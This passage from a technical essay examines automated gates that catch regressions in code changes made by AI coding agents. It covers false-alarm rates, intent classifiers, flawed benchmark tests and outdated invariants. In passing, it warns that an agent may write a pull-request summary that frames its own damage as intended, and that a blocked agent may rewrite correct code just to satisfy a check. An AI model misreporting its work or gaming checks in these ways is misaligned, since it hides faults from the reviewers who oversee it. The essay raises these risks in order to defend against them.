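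Even after filtering and human review, most of the remaining alarms were false. The team contacted engineers about 41 differences, and the engineers confirmed 8 (19.5%) as real problems, including 4 that would have caused serious failures. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Harman and colleagues had proposed a target of 80%, or four real problems for every false alarm. The system produced about one real problem for every four false alarms.

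Becker and colleagues consider this acceptable because an engineer needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. The engineer received a short question about the behaviour and needed to look at the test only if the answer was surprising. At five minutes each, the 33 other cases would have taken less than three hours, or about 20 minutes for each confirmed problem. This estimate excludes the computing and the work of the people who chose which cases to send.

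The evidence that the scores separate good changes from bad ones is weaker. Becker and colleagues compared scores for changes that reviewers had accepted with scores for changes that developers had abandoned, reverted or sent back for revision. Five of six comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction when the tests treated the change as faulty, but only one of six did when the tests used the inferred purpose. Developers also abandon changes for reasons other than bugs, so these labels are at best a rough guide to which changes were bad.

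### Where the intention comes from

Other systems also compare a change in behaviour with its stated purpose. *Testora* (2025) uses the text of a pull request to classify differences in behaviour as intended or unintended. It found 19 real problems in open-source projects. On average, each pull request took 12.3 minutes of computing time and cost $0.003. *DiffTestGen* (2026) applied Testora's classifier to 70 pull requests with changed behaviour. The classifier flagged seven as regressions, and five of those were real. *DiffTestGen* didn't inspect the other 63, so the number of missed regressions is unknown.

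ORION, a system presented in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026), constrains the model more. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, such as identical results before and after the change. For the rest, the model answers five yes-or-no questions based on two descriptions, one of the behaviour that should change and one of the behaviour that should not. In the identifier example, the first might contain "the new endpoint returns strings" and the second "existing endpoints return the same responses as before". With these statements, a model can tell the requested endpoint from existing endpoints that the change broke.

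All of these methods need a reliable account of what the change was for. A coding agent that writes a pull request may also write its title and summary. If the agent wrongly converted every identifier to a string, the summary may present this as the purpose, and the classifier will then accept the damage as intended. Harman and colleagues warn of a similar circularity when one model summarises code and another uses the summary to test that code. An edit gate should therefore take the intention from the original request, which the agent can't edit.

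### Tests that reject correct code

Sometimes a test that developers wrote and accepted is at fault. OpenAI found many such tests when it audited part of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The detailed breakdown is more varied:

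- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. They required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.
- Another 5.1% had other faults.

One of the narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to include a program's type information in diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the original developers created, but the task description never mentions that name. A correct solution that gives the function a different name fails before the tests run.

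A tool that learns from this test has the same fault. It could infer that the module must always contain `get_annotation`, and a gate would then reject a change in which an agent renamed the function and updated all the code that used it. Running the candidate against the accepted code doesn't reveal the problem, because that code contains the detail the test requires. Replay could reveal it only if a later accepted commit changed that detail.

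Tests that are too broad for a benchmark can still be right for the project. In SymPy, a mathematics library, one accepted change fixed three bugs in the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. This is unfair to an agent that has read only the description, but the maintainers wanted all three fixes, so an invariant learned from those tests could be correct. The 59.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many learned invariants would be wrong.

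The selection of problems also raises the figure. Faulty tests are one reason a model fails a problem repeatedly, so they should be more common among these 138 problems than among the other 362. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, which would be 16.4% of the whole benchmark if none of the other 362 were faulty. The true share is probably between the two figures. The pass rates for SWE-bench Verified given earlier therefore count some correct patches as failures.

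### Invariants that go out of date

An invariant can be right for years and then become an obstacle. When developers migrate code from an old pattern to a new one, the old pattern remains the most common until the migration is well advanced. JetBrains ran into this problem when an agent moved TeamCity code to a new database interface but kept the old design around it. A tool that learns rules by counting how often patterns occur would learn the pattern the team was trying to remove.

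Giving more weight to recent commits helps. One way is to halve a commit's weight every six months:

weight = 0.5^(age in months / 6)

Suppose 40 commits from two years ago used the old database interface and 5 commits from this month use the new one. Each old commit has a weight of 1/16, so together they count for 2.5, while the recent ones count for about 5. The new interface therefore has more total weight, although the old one has eight times as many commits.

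If the bug fix behind the refund limit is four years old, the same formula gives the limit a weight of only 1/256, or about 0.4%. Nobody has changed the limit since then because it still works. For rules like this, a better measure of age is the time since a person last confirmed the rule. Recency is more useful for choosing between two competing patterns than for judging a rule that has no alternative.

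During a migration, a gate can also check the direction of change. It can let existing uses of the old interface remain but reject any edit that adds to them:

```python
def check_migration(before, after):
    old_uses = before.count_calls("old_db.query")
    assert after.count_calls("old_db.query") <= old_uses
```

This wouldn't have caught the mistake in TeamCity, where the agent did replace the calls. Checking the structure around them would take a more detailed rule or a reviewer.

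Some invariants go out of date without any change to the code. Harman and colleagues note that new regulations or a developer's change of mind can alter what a program should do. If a new law required the payments service to add compensation to some refunds, the total could rightly exceed the original charge. The repository's history would show no sign of the new rule until someone changed the code, and the gate would then block the change that the law required.

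Relearning everything at regular intervals with a tool like Oca takes little computing time but could take a lot of human effort. Oca reported around 3,400 invariants for each of the six projects that Arvan and colleagues sampled. If relearning changed 5% of them, someone would have about 170 differences to review for each project, which would take about 14 hours at five minutes each. The project would also have to repeat its replay, because it had measured its false-alarm rate on the old set. It is more practical to relearn only the invariants for code that has changed substantially, and to ask people only about the differences.

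Meta avoids the problem by not keeping its tests. Its system creates them for one change and never adds them to the codebase, so there is nothing to maintain (Meta, 2026). However, the tests don't record past bugs. They must also pass on the old code, so they can't call a function that the change adds, such as the agent's new bulk-refund function. But a refund limit learned from the old bug fix could have caught the fault.

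### How strictly to enforce

The case for strict enforcement is that silent damage can do far more harm than a rejected edit. An agent can usually try again within minutes of a rejection, but an unnoticed fault may remain for years, like the kernel bugs that KNighter found. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, regressions were the most common type of first failure for every model and made up 37% to 55% of first failures, although a language model assigned these labels.

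A simple comparison shows when blocking is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a violation is a real regression, D the cost of letting a regression through, and B the cost of blocking a good edit. On average, blocking is cheaper if:

p × D > (1 − p) × B

If p were 19.5%, as it was for the cases Meta sent to its engineers, blocking would be worthwhile whenever a regression did more than about four times as much harm as a wrongly blocked edit. An excessive refund could easily meet this condition, but a change in the format of an identifier that only one internal tool uses might not.

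If a gate strictly enforces every detail it has learned, it also preserves details that nobody chose, such as the name `get_annotation`. People can retire a bad invariant, but only after someone notices that it is bad. A human developer who is blocked for no good reason is likely to complain, while an agent may rewrite correct code to satisfy the check. To catch these cases, a project could record every blocked edit and have someone review a sample.

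Strict enforcement can also make people ignore alarms. Harman and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can lead engineers to abandon a testing tool. Making each alarm quick to dismiss reduces the burden, but people who dismiss four alarms out of five may start dismissing the fifth without thinking. Meta's results don't rule this out, because the team sent only 41 messages over about six weeks. An agent that works all day could trigger that many much sooner.

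A project can limit both problems by blocking automatically only when an invariant has a known reason and a violation would be hard to undo. The refund limit meets both conditions. The rule that identifiers are numbers has no recorded reason, and breaking it poses no obvious danger, so a violation should lead to a question until someone confirms that other programs depend on the rule.
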